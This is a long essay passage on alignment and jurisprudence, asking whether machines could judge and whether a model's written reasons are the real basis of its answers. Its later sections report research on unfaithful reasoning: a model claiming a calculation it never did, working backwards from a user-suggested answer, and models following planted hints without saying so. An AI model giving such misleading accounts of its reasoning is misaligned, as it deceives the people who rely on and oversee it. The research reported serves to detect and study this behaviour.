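Developers of language models don't usually write out a logic or a table of credences, but Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that their methods have the same structure as adjudication. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on human values, and jurisprudence both try to guide a powerful decision-maker through unforeseen situations. Hart described two ways of doing this in advance, both of which AI developers use: stating general rules and giving examples in the form of precedents.

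The basic training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a model to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. In a variant called Constitutional AI, an AI system does the comparing, guided by a written list of principles. Caputo likens these principles to the ones Dworkin's judges use to choose among readings that fit the law.

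Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed working from cases instead. They collected legal questions from an online forum and asked lawyers which facts would change the right answer, such as whether a user was a minor. A language model then varied those facts to produce many new cases, and members of the public judged possible answers to them. The researchers hope that models will extrapolate from these cases as lawyers do from precedent. Nobody had trained a model this way when Caputo wrote. He connects the proposal to the view of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein that judges reason mainly by analogy and can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the principle behind it.

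For Pell's city, the first approach might mean telling a model to treat tenants fairly. The second might mean giving it rulings on cases that differ in why the tenant was away (in hospital, in prison or nursing a relative). Caputo argues that neither is enough by itself. A word like "fairly" gets its content from examples, so a model given only the principle will take the meaning from its training text. But examples do not show which of their features matter. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from this alone exactly what to copy. Sunstein concedes that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so anyone drawing an analogy needs some idea of which resemblances are relevant. Caputo therefore wants people to deliberate about rules and examples together, with AI drafting both.

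The comparison explains well how people communicate standards, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is in the position of a judge. A precedent gives Renner a reason to rule the same way, and she can answer that reason by showing that her case differs. Training changes what a model tends to write, and could do so even if the model treats nothing as a reason. Caputo himself notes that Dworkin's judge differs from a model that merely fits its data, because she looks from the start for readings that express a principle of justice.

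### Kant's regress of rules

Kant gave a general reason to expect gaps in any written procedure. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he described judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. Any rules for doing this would also require either judgment or further rules to apply them. Since the rules cannot go on forever, at some point a person must apply one without another to tell her how. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent people can practise but cannot learn as a set of instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them because they lack natural judgment or have too little experience of actual cases.

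The sixty-night clause soon leads to the regress. If Pell did go home in the sixth week but lay awake until morning, a court would have to decide whether she "slept" there. The legislature could add that a night counts if the tenant is in bed at home between midnight and five, but a court would then have to decide about a tenant who spent those hours in an armchair because of a bad back. Defining "bed" would raise further questions. The gap appears in Olson's logic when somebody chooses how to describe the maxim, and in Renner's table when she chooses the numbers.

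A computer program seems to escape the regress only because someone has already sorted its input, so the program can follow its instructions without interpreting them. The program that counts Pell's nights, for example, relies on the nurse who kept the ward log.

### Stader on calculation and judgment

In *Algorithms Don't Have A Future*, Stader (2024) builds a general account of computers on this dependence. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that the American officials who planned the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later used this contrast to warn that calculation was replacing judgment. Stader thinks it cannot, because calculation transforms quantities and only human judgment relates them to real objects and purposes. For example, someone could describe every step in the workings of a traffic light and still not know what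 a traffic light is.

People have to make judgments before a calculation starts. A recipe may call for a dash of salt, and a cook learns how much that is from other cooks and from tasting the cake. An engineer who builds a cake machine has to decide how much salt to add, when to add it and where in the bowl, and her choices are then fixed in the machine. Stader argues that neural networks, which learn patterns from data, depend on people in a similar way. People label the examples or decide what counts as success. Even when a network finds patterns in unlabelled data, people have selected the data and must say what the resulting groups mean.

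He concludes that people can use an algorithm's output only in a "prejudiced" way. A prejudice, in his neutral sense, is an earlier judgment that someone relies on without re-examining it, and nobody could get through a day without many of them. A person can re-examine her prejudices when experience contradicts them, but he thinks an algorithm cannot do the same with the assumptions built into it. He therefore wants developers to disclose the human judgments behind a system, including how they chose its data, and considers this more important than disclosing its technical workings.

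Stader's main example is Delphi, a research system trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, many about everyday situations. When he asked whether he could kill a tyrant, Delphi's answer was that it was wrong. When he capitalized "Tyrant", the answer changed to okay. This error in one early system is little evidence about later ones. Stader's more general complaint is that Delphi had statistics about what people had said, while someone making a moral judgment can give reasons and reconsider them. Olson has a related worry about learning morality from data, because a record of what people judge does not establish what they ought to judge.

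### Skill without stated rules

Learned systems offer a reply to Kant's regress. His argument shows that nobody can put the whole of judgment into rules for applying rules, but it leaves open whether a machine could have the skill that remains. Caputo observes that developers cannot formally define "helpful", yet they can train a model to be more helpful by having people rank its answers. He also reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful answers better than one trained on human feedback alone, although more specific principles gave the researchers finer control. It had applied a vague phrase to cases that the phrase did not describe. Kant thought that people sharpen their judgment through examples, which is roughly how the model acquired this ability.

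A system can follow rules at one level and apply concepts without stated rules at another. A trained model follows the rules of arithmetic, but those rules contain no definition of harm, just as the laws governing Renner's brain cells contain no definition of negligence. The regress therefore counts against Olson's logic as a complete account of moral judgment but does not rule out judgment by a trained model.

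Stader cannot separate Renner from language models just by noting that models get their concepts and purposes from people, because on his own account she gets hers from a tradition. He thinks she differs from them because she lives towards an open future and can revise her concepts as she applies them. Current language models weaken the contrast about revising concepts, because a model can reason from a user's point that a night in hospital is a strange case of "sleeping elsewhere". Experiments could test whether it would notice the problem unprompted and keep to a sound reading under pressure. The contrast about an open future concerns whether anything is at stake for the system, and the regress of rules does not bear on that.

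Part of the objection still holds. If a model extends the principle about profiting from wrongs to the city's bus, somebody has to judge whether it did so correctly. No rulebook can settle this, for the reason Kant gave. Developers may ask another model to check, but Caputo warns that they then have two models to align. Human courts handle the same difficulty by making one court's decision final, which ends the dispute without proving that the court was right. A city that used a machine would likewise have to choose who makes the final decision.

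Accepting the reply also means losing much of what made a written procedure attractive. Anyone who knows the logic can check Olson's proof line by line and object to the third fact, and a lawyer can challenge the 30 in Renner's table. A trained skill has no written steps or values to challenge, so people have to assess it largely as they assess a new judge, by giving it cases and examining the results.

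## The view that judging belongs to an office held among equals

Suppose lawyers tested a machine on a thousand old tenancy cases and agreed that it ruled better than Judge Renner. Some people would still not let it decide whether Dora Pell keeps her home. They think judgment is an act between members of a community who live under the same law and answer to one another for how they apply it. A machine is not a member, however well it rules. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* reports a brief version of this view from Katherine Forrest, a former American federal judge, who told an audience that AI "is of us, but not actually us", whereas the moral code behind the law comes from rules that people have agreed on over time. In *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Scottish Legal News reports that the retired UK Supreme Court justice would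 let AI summarise documents but never take over the human role of judging.

The view concerns legitimacy, so its defenders can leave open whether a machine could have a conscience. But they have to explain what Pell would lose if a machine ruled well.

### Role-reversibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) propose a condition for judging, role-reversibility, that does not depend on results. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should be liable to suffer the effects of such decisions themselves, and that judge and judged must be able, in some meaningful sense, to change places. People often defend human judges by saying that they catch mistakes machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect that argument to weaken as machines improve.

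Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A woman who helps convict a neighbour of theft is bound by the same theft law, and the neighbour might later sit on a jury that tries her. They think this leads a juror to reflect "there but for the grace of god". It also makes the verdict an exercise of self-rule, because the people who impose the law live under it. They consider this one of the best reasons for keeping juries, but do not claim that juries arose because of it. They add that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants.

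How far human courts meet the condition depends on how strictly one reads it. A court can take a ten-year-old into care, but she cannot sit as a judge, and the judge cannot become a child again. Their roles are reversible only over a lifetime, since the judge was once a child and the child may one day judge. Someone whose disability means she will never serve on a jury cannot exchange roles even over a lifetime, though a judge could become disabled too. The condition is therefore more plausible if it requires only that the judge could be judged, not that everyone who is judged could also judge.

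A foreign tourist on trial for theft fits this weaker version, since the judge must not steal either. An asylum seeker does not, because a judge never has to ask her own country for asylum. Judicial immunity is less of a problem than it looks. Tamez and Symons note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that people usually cannot sue judges for what they do in office, so Pell could not sue Renner over the eviction. But Renner would still be subject to the sixty-night clause if she rented a flat from the city. A ruler whom no court could try for anything would not meet the condition.

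The condition also explains part of what was wrong with the fugitive slave cases. Joseph Swan, the Ohio judge who kept a man in prison for helping a fugitive, could picture himself as the prisoner because a court might have tried him for the same act. But he was in no danger of being enslaved, and the law he upheld did the most harm to people who had no prospect of becoming judges.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, a human judge may apply a harsh law carelessly if she will never face it, or bend the law to favour people like herself. A machine with no home, income or relatives would not be tempted to bend the law in this way, and its makers could test it for carelessness. Role-reversibility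 might then be necessary for human judges but not for machines. This is a good reply if role-reversibility only protects people from bad rulings. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it does more, and in later work they connect it with mercy.

### Equity and mercy

Equity corrects a law whose general wording leads to injustice in a case its makers did not foresee, such as Pell's. Mercy is leniency out of compassion, even towards someone who has no complaint against the law. A tenant who spent a year travelling and came home terminally ill could ask only for mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. They would therefore keep some decisions for people even if machines became better in every utilitarian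 sense.

Not everyone wants judges to show equity or mercy. The legal philosopher Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, recalls that Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard" and thought mercy to offenders was, with narrow exceptions, the highest injustice. A strict Kantian would therefore have little reason to object that machines lack mercy. Tasioulas himself has defended both values, though he treats them as separate from the rule of law. He argues that a judge who departs from a rule for the sake of equity is not being arbitrary, because she has objective reasons for doing so. He adds that the law itself can provide for mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency.

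These points weaken the claim that nobody could automate mercy. If equity follows reasons, a machine that reliably recognised those reasons could apply equity, and it could also follow a guideline on repentance. The machine may be unable to offer the forbearance of someone who knows she might have done the same. An offender might value that forbearance, but probably less than the shorter sentence.

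### Answering for a ruling

Tasioulas's main argument concerns the rule of law, which he considers the most promising value for supporters of machine judges to appeal to. He defines it narrowly, drawing on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. On this account, laws must be general, public, clear, consistent and fairly stable. They must apply only to future conduct and demand only what people can do, and officials must follow the law as announced, a requirement Fuller called congruence.

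Human judges often fail to treat like cases alike. In the American asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Cass Sunstein argues that an algorithm would give the same answer in identical cases, whether in January or in June. That is true of a fixed formula, but a trained system may change its answer when someone rewords the question, as Delphi did when only the capitalization of one letter changed.

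Tasioulas replies that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy, their ability to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on their conclusions. How a court reaches a ruling therefore matters, as does whether the ruling matches the law. In a comparison he takes from Plato's *Laws*, slave doctors, who mostly treated slaves, prescribed by trial and error and explained nothing. Free doctors questioned their patients, explained the illness and prescribed nothing without consent. Tasioulas fears that litigants before a machine would be like the slave doctors' patients, without a proper explanation or what he calls answerability and reciprocity.

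Answerability depends on commitment. When Renner rules, she commits herself to following the law and to this ruling as a lawful one, and Pell can hold her to both. Tasioulas thinks litigants have reason to value this even when they lose and believe the judge was wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even if the human might make more errors, though she would choose the algorithm herself. Lat also mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer.

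Reciprocity means that citizens plan their lives by the same law that officials apply, so citizens and officials treat each other as people who can act on reasons. Tasioulas finds reciprocity both among human beings in general and among members of one political community. This distinction helps explain the tourist's position, since she has the first kind of reciprocity with her judge but not the second.

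The argument from answerability depends more on the nature of minds than the argument from role-reversibility. Tasioulas denies that a machine can answer for a ruling because he thinks it cannot stand back and decide whether to commit itself to the law. A system that met the functional definition of self-commitment would put that claim in doubt. The argument from role-reversibility would still exclude such a system from judging, because even a machine that kept its commitments perfectly would have no home that a ruling could take away.

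### The dignity of the judiciary

Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity everyone has as a human being, which nobody can lose, from the dignity that comes with an office, such as a judge's. The state confers judicial dignity by appointing someone, and robes and forms of address reinforce it. Judges diminish it when they take bribes or do not know the law, and governments diminish it when they defy court orders. They imagine an appellate judge, Cynthia, who is walking to lunch when a stranger spits near her feet. He has insulted her, but her judicial dignity is intact because he does not know she is a judge and she is not acting as one.

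Tamez and Symons think AI could diminish this dignity even if no one misbehaves. Judges earn respect partly by working through hard questions and giving reasons, and a judge who relied on a program for this would be overseeing its output instead. She might seem passive if she followed the program and irrational if she rejected its advice. They also don't think a program can replace a trusted colleague, who presses a judge until she really reconsiders. They would let judges use AI as they would a law clerk, provided judges can check its reasoning and make every final decision.

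Pell might ask why a judge's status should matter to her. Tamez and Symons answer that it is part of a society's "critical social infrastructure", since people must trust the courts to accept rulings they dislike. They consider the objection that fairer outcomes would be worth some loss of status, and reply that current tools bring too few benefits to justify it. That reply will fail if the tools improve enough. The argument also works only while the public respects human judges more than machines, and years of delay could change that. Tamez and Symons also accept that society may sometimes be better off when a role loses dignity.

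### "Are Judges Human?"

The American lawyer Jerome Frank, who later became a judge, asked in 1931, "Are Judges Human?" He answered that they are "incurably human" and so have to exercise judgment. In *Algorithms and adjudication*, Lucy (2023) asks whether judges have to be human. He argues against people he calls technological evangelists, who predict that data and computing will make the law completely certain and leave courts with almost nothing to decide. They also expect machines to remove biases they consider pervasive among judges.

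Lucy thinks this misunderstands what appeal courts do. Cases reach them because the law is in doubt, perhaps because no existing rule clearly applies, two rules conflict, or lawyers disagree about what a rule means. Sometimes every available answer is morally troubling, as when English judges had to rule on separating conjoined twins. Settled law can also change. In 1951 the English Court of Appeal held that people who made careless statements owed no duty of care to those who relied on them without a contract. The House of Lords decided in 1963 that they could owe one. A program that had learned the law perfectly in 1951 would have kept giving the old answer unless it could also judge that the answer was wrong.

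Lucy defends what he calls the standard view, on which good adjudication is transparent, rational, impartial, legitimate and fairly predictable. He doubts that neural networks can make it transparent or rational, and concludes that the evangelists want to replace adjudication rather than improve it. His case against the idea of a legal system without hard cases is convincing. But none of his five virtues requires a human judge by definition, and a constitution could give a machine the authority to decide. His argument is much weaker against a machine that can handle hard cases and give reasons that really explain its rulings.

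*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) relays the legal scholar Robert Post's point that a judge who only mirrors public opinion has not judged. If Renner commissioned a poll on Pell's eviction and announced the result, she might reach the right ruling, but the arguments Pell and the city made before her would have played no part in it. A machine that predicted which ruling most people would approve would have the same fault, though a machine that weighed the arguments need not. Renner's membership of the community puts her under the same law as Pell, but if Post is right, it does not entitle her to rule by whatever their neighbours think.

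### McCallum's case for a robot judge

The lawyer Zoe McCallum argued the opposite case at a media law conference in 2026. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is an edited version of her speech, which it credits to Claude "as told to" her. The speech was written for a debate and may not reflect her own opinion. McCallum argues that a machine familiar with every judgment would rule more consistently than people do. She compares how judges assess honesty from a witness's face to reading tea leaves. She shares Volokh's view that judges often find their reasons after they decide, and adds that research into the inner workings of models may eventually show how a machine reached its ruling. Finally, she argues that a machine would be faster. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, reached 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some defendants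 and complainants wait three to five years for a trial.

McCallum also challenges the idea that judges are the equals of the people they judge. Official statistics show that 1.6 per cent of judges are Black, up from 1.4 per cent ten years earlier. About 70 per cent of court judges are former barristers, and nearly as many are at least 50. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that judges have to live under the same law as defendants but don't have to resemble them. But a judge who cannot imagine renting a flat from the city is less likely to think that she could have been in Pell's place. This is a strong reason to appoint a wider range of judges, but a weaker reason to appoint a machine, since a machine could not be in Pell's place at all.

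In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a short reply, Downes (2026) agrees that people are more biased than AI, but objects that being judged by a machine still "doesn't feel right" and that the speech doesn't identify the reason. He argues that people sense countless variations in one another's circumstances without being able to name them, and that AIs are "still toys" compared with a brain of 86 billion neurons. This is a claim about ability, so tests could refute it. Tasioulas gives the feeling a better defence, because on his account litigants want somebody to take responsibility for what happens to them. None of the advantages McCallum cites satisfies that wish, though the backlog shows how long litigants may have to wait for a human judge.

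### Lotteries and arbitrators

If two families on the waiting list had equal claims to an empty flat, the city could fairly draw lots for it, even though a lottery cannot change places with anyone, gives no reasons and is not accountable to anybody. People accept this because a lottery isn't presented as a judgment of anyone. But if a court drew lots to decide Pell's eviction, it would ignore the statute, the bus and her nineteen years in the flat, and she could rightly complain that nobody had considered her case.

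The American asylum system is harder for this view to explain. Each applicant had a human judge who answered for the ruling, but her chances depended so heavily on which judge she got that the process was almost a lottery. Asylum judges also fail the test of role-reversibility. Using human judges did little there to secure the equality that is supposed to justify using them.

Arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a dispute appoint, raise a different difficulty. Two shipping companies may choose a Swiss engineer who has never owned a ship and does not live under the law that governs their contract. She could not easily change places with either company, but her ruling is legitimate because they agreed to accept it. If consent can replace membership of a community, the companies could presumably agree on a machine too. The objection to machine judges is therefore strongest where a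 court imposes its authority, as it does on Pell or on a criminal defendant. A clause in Pell's lease accepting machine judgment would do little to weaken the objection if she could not have rented the flat without signing it.

### Delay, error and cost

Suppose, for illustration, that human judges got 80 in every thousand tenancy cases wrong and a machine got 50 wrong. Anyone who insisted on human judges would have to justify the 30 extra mistakes to the people who suffered from them. A tenant who wrongly lost a small deposit might be content that her judge could have been in her place, but a tenant who wrongly lost her home probably would not. Tasioulas allows for such trade-offs. He accepts that reciprocity may lose some or all of its value when rulings systematically depart from the law, and he expects the balance to differ between kinds of case. He adds that human judges could at least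 become properly answerable, which gives people something to hope for, but that hope is little comfort to a tenant who has already lost her home.

Reserving judgment for human judges does more harm when courts are slow. Tasioulas cites OECD research which found that only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and he reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. People who never get a hearing do not benefit from a judge being answerable. But governments could use AI to help judges, as Tamez and Symons propose, and so reduce the backlog without replacing them.

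If governments use machines as judges, it matters whose cases the machines decide. Plato's slave doctors existed partly to relieve their masters of caring for the sick. If people who could pay kept human judges while tenants like Pell got a machine, the arrangement would treat the tenants as people of lower standing, even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

### Making a machine answerable

Supporters of machine judges can point out that the people who choose the training data, test the system and put it to work would still answer for it. Tasioulas agrees, but thinks this is a different kind of responsibility. The designers answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, for rulings they often did not foresee, and none of them decided Pell's case. The city could give Pell someone to hold to account by having a named official read the file, hear Pell and either adopt the machine's ruling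 as her own or replace it. The official would, however, need much of the time that Renner needs now.

Juries show that people sometimes accept less than full answerability. They are the best example of role-reversibility, but jurors deliberate in secret and normally give no reasons. Tamez and Symons think people tolerate this because they trust the procedure and know that particular people made the decision. Professional judges sign and explain their rulings, but many of them judge people whose position they will never share. Since human courts can be legitimate without being fully answerable or fully role-reversible, a machine's failure to meet one of these conditions counts seriously against it but does not automatically disqualify it.

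No institution can make a machine live under the law as a tenant does, but a city can subject the people who adopt the machine to its rulings. If the machine judged the councillors' own cases about leases, custody and speeding fines, they would have a strong reason to keep it accurate and to push to repeal laws like the sixty-night clause. For a parking fine, that protection and a right of appeal to a person are probably enough. When Pell's home is at stake, she can reasonably ask for a person to hear her case from the start, unless the wait would be ruinous or the human judges are much worse than the machine.

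## Are the reasons a machine gives the reasons for its ruling?

If a machine ruled on Dora Pell's tenancy, it could print an opinion with its order. Pell might read that a landlord may not recover a flat from a tenant whom the landlord put in hospital. But she could still ask whether this was the machine's rationale, meaning the reason it actually ruled as it did, or just a reason that suited the ruling. Functionalists think a machine could in principle have a rationale. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that no machine of the present kind could have one, however good its rulings became.

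### The Martian and the syntax monster

His argument uses two imaginary judges. One, a Martian like Dennett's, lives in a universe where physical laws determine everything, and uses those laws to work out what a human judge would have written had she presided. The other, the syntax monster, lives in a universe where the patterns in existing texts determine all future texts. It studies the parties' briefs and other writings and predicts the judge's opinion from how words were arranged before. Both get every word right, and the people of each universe let them replace the human judges.

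Suppose the Martian and the monster each rule that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only say that, given the arrangement of particles, a human judge's printer would have produced this ruling. The monster can only say that certain patterns of letters regularly go with others. These answers explain why the text would appear, but they give Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle, because a forecast isn't the justification he asked for.

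This sets a low standard for judges, since the reason does not have to be a good one. A judge who says only that there is a rule meets it, and so does a tyrant who cites his own whim, because each offers something as a justification. Many jobs don't have to meet this standard. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, for example, because her forecasts already rest on correlations.

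Ebrahimi Afrouzi then argues that every AI system of the present kind is in the monster's position. On his account, such systems find correlations in past data and use them to predict. People speak metaphorically when they say that a program decides whether a post is hate speech, because the program predicts whether a human moderator would flag the post. Better data would make the predictions more accurate, but they would still rest on correlations. He concludes that a ruling by such a system has no rationale and would be invalid in any legal system worth having. The argument does not require the machine to make mistakes, lack consciousness or misunderstand words. Unlike Davis's argument, it also does not depend on how much moral judgment the law demands.

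### Reasons found afterwards

Under Volokh's persuasion test, a machine only has to give reasons that support its ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such reasons would have had nothing to do with how the machine ruled. A bystander could also think up a justification for the Martian judge's ruling, and that justification would be no more connected to how the judge ruled if it came from the judge's own printer.

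Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that judges' published reasons often don't fully justify the result, but that people have grounds to accept it anyway because the court used a process that decides by reasons. This responds to the claim, which Volokh might make, that a good justification is enough wherever it comes from. In some hard cases no answer is right in advance, and an outcome becomes right partly because a defensible process reached it. A machine that ruled by correlation would lack that support. A court could require someone to justify each of the machine's rulings independently to the parties before letting it stand, but then a human judge would have to decide every case afresh. Reviewing only appealed cases would not help, since every loser could appeal on the ground that the ruling had no rationale.

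This reply is compatible with Cox's argument that honest judges sometimes publish reasons they did not act on. Judge Renner, who weighs two principles by her confidence in each, would still be ruling on normative grounds if her opinion left out the weighing. She would therefore meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard, which requires only that some norm be part of the basis for the ruling. A litigant may reasonably also want the norm in the opinion to be the one the judge actually relied on.

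### From correlations to reasons

The weakest step in the argument is from "computed by correlations" to "not based on reasons". Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only predict from patterns of text, but people have to find out how a real network makes its predictions. A law student who cares only about marks tries to predict which answers her examiner will accept. She might do this by memorising old papers or by working out what the law requires. If she works it out, legal rules guide her answer even though her aim is to predict. Developers likewise train a language model to predict text without specifying how it must do so, and applying the rule may be the most reliable way to predict what a careful judge would write. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that imitating the steps by which people think through a problem is itself reasoning, because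 it can produce new information.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi cannot reject this possibility by rejecting functionalism, because he says in a footnote that functionalism may be true. He claims that a human judge and a machine judge differ in function, even if the machine sounds like a human judge, which means that something in Renner plays the role of a reason and nothing in the machine does. That is a claim about what happens inside machines, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

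A common objection is that human brains also work by cause and effect, so if a causal explanation ruled out reasons, no human judge would ever have ruled for a reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human courts without showing that machines rule for reasons. He also thinks the objection compares different levels of description, because the counterpart of a firing nerve cell is the current in a computer's circuits, not the algorithm's statistical process. That process arises from the current at a higher level, much as normative reasoning arises from the activity of nerve cells. At that higher level, he says, people have reasons and machines have only correlations. He adds that most philosophers think mental states cannot be reduced to brain events, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to what its circuits do.

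He is right about the circuits, but he assumes that there is no level above the statistical one. Patterns in the numbers inside a language model might stand for things like Texas or a landlord's fault, and affect one another in ways that reflect what they stand for. If so, the network would have a higher level at which reasons might operate. The point about reduction does not rule this out, since a Martian who tracked every current in a chess computer could fail to notice that it was defending its queen, just as Dennett's Martians missed the stockbroker's order.

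### Steps inside a network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs of such a level in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to concepts that people recognise. They then traced how these features influenced one another as the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that the model got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. To check this, they suppressed the features for Texas in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was combining a real inference with a shortcut.

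In this experiment, "Texas" worked like a premise, because replacing it changed the conclusion as logic requires. A description of the model purely as correlations between words might be true but would leave this out. The result counts against the idea that a system trained on correlations can have no level above them. It does not refute Ebrahimi Afrouzi's conclusion about judges, because a fact about geography is not a norm. To refute that conclusion, researchers would have to show that a principle such as "nobody may profit from his own wrong" can also work like a premise in a ruling.

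The same researchers also found that the model's written reasoning sometimes matched how it reached its answer and sometimes did not. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation it claimed to do. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers saw no evidence of a calculation. In a third test, a user suggested the final answer to a problem involving the same cosine. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate figure, then presented the figure as the result of a calculation. A judge who picks the winner and then looks for law to support the choice also works backwards from a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. These examples therefore show that the model's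 written reasoning can be accurate or inaccurate, but not how often it is either.

### Swapping the law

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven openly available language models the facts of a case and told them to name the legal authority they relied on before giving a verdict. They then kept the facts the same and changed the law. For example, a model might have to decide whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether, on the same facts, it had violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and the type of case, but changing the law changed their verdicts much less often.

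| Material | What the researchers changed | How often the verdict changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases | The article or area of law in question | 30 to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in question | 43 to 50% |
| Extracts from US judgments | The name of the cited precedent | 0 to 22% |

The low figures in the last row are not as bad as they look. The researchers changed only the precedent's name in the extract, to "Doe v. Roe". If a printer's error changed the name of *Riggs v. Palmer* in Renner's papers, nobody would want her to rule differently. An unchanged verdict can also be correct in the other two rows, since the facts may violate neither article.

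The researchers therefore looked separately at the contract cases in which the correct answer did change. Each model had twelve such cases and changed its verdict in only six to eight of them. Incompetence may still explain the failures, because the models' accuracy on the contracts was between 58 and 77 per cent, and a model that misreads a contract can go wrong while trying to apply the right clause. On the main human rights comparison, swapping the article changed 31 to 59 per cent of verdicts, while rewording the question changed 14 to 23 per cent, so the law made some difference. Each test had only thirty cases, and the models were far from the strongest available. The study gives good reason not to treat a model's citation of a law as proof that the law was the reason for its verdict, but it does not show that the models ignored the law.

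Training may narrow the gap between the reasons a model gives and the reasons for its ruling. *JPO* (2026) describes a model for predicting criminal judgments that learns from explanations written by a second model, the teacher. In early experiments the teacher had access to the real judgment and wrote explanations backwards from the result. The researchers then constrained it to reason forwards. To test the effect, lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases so that the outcome should change. The model's predictions changed accordingly markedly more often after training on the constrained explanations than after training on the unconstrained ones.

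### Planted hints

Another way to check written reasoning is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and in another, it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer. A second AI system judged whether the model's reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models, with an average of about 70 per cent. Another method of classifying the same cases gave an average of 83 per cent, so the figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement.

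The location of the acknowledgement matters more for courts. Reasoning models first write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. In a rougher keyword count, about 88 per cent of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For one model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If Pell received only the machine's final opinion, she could miss an influence that was plain in its working text.

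*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is fair, since every explanation leaves out most of what led to a decision. If a clerk's remark reminds Renner of a precedent and she rules on the precedent, her opinion need not mention the clerk. But the objection does not apply when a model takes its answer from a supposed professor and then presents an unrelated argument for it.

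Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of rationalization inside three small models. They trained a probe, a program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether a hint would change the model's answer. They used only cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Before the model had written a word, the probe predicted the change about as well as a separate AI monitor that could read all the finished reasoning.

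An early answer is not always a sign of bad faith, however. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared when probes could detect a model's final answer inside it with when a monitor could tell the answer from the written reasoning. It measured the difference between the rates at which the two kinds of accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on fairly easy questions that mostly tested recall, and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. On the easy questions, the model had often settled on its answer while its text still read as if it were deliberating. On the hard ones, writing the steps seems to have helped it reach the answer. A second model showed the same contrast less strongly.

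Renner would probably show a similar difference. She can see at once that seventy-four is more than sixty, and her opinion is still honest if she then writes out the comparison. The result is encouraging for machine judges because reasons matter most in hard cases. But these questions had a single correct answer, while a hard legal case may have several defensible ones, which makes it easier to argue for whichever one the judge reached first.

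### Explanations that predict behaviour

If a stated reason is real, it should help people predict what the machine will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including leading commercial ones. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other AI systems then predicted its decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors the predictors made without them. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even if that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

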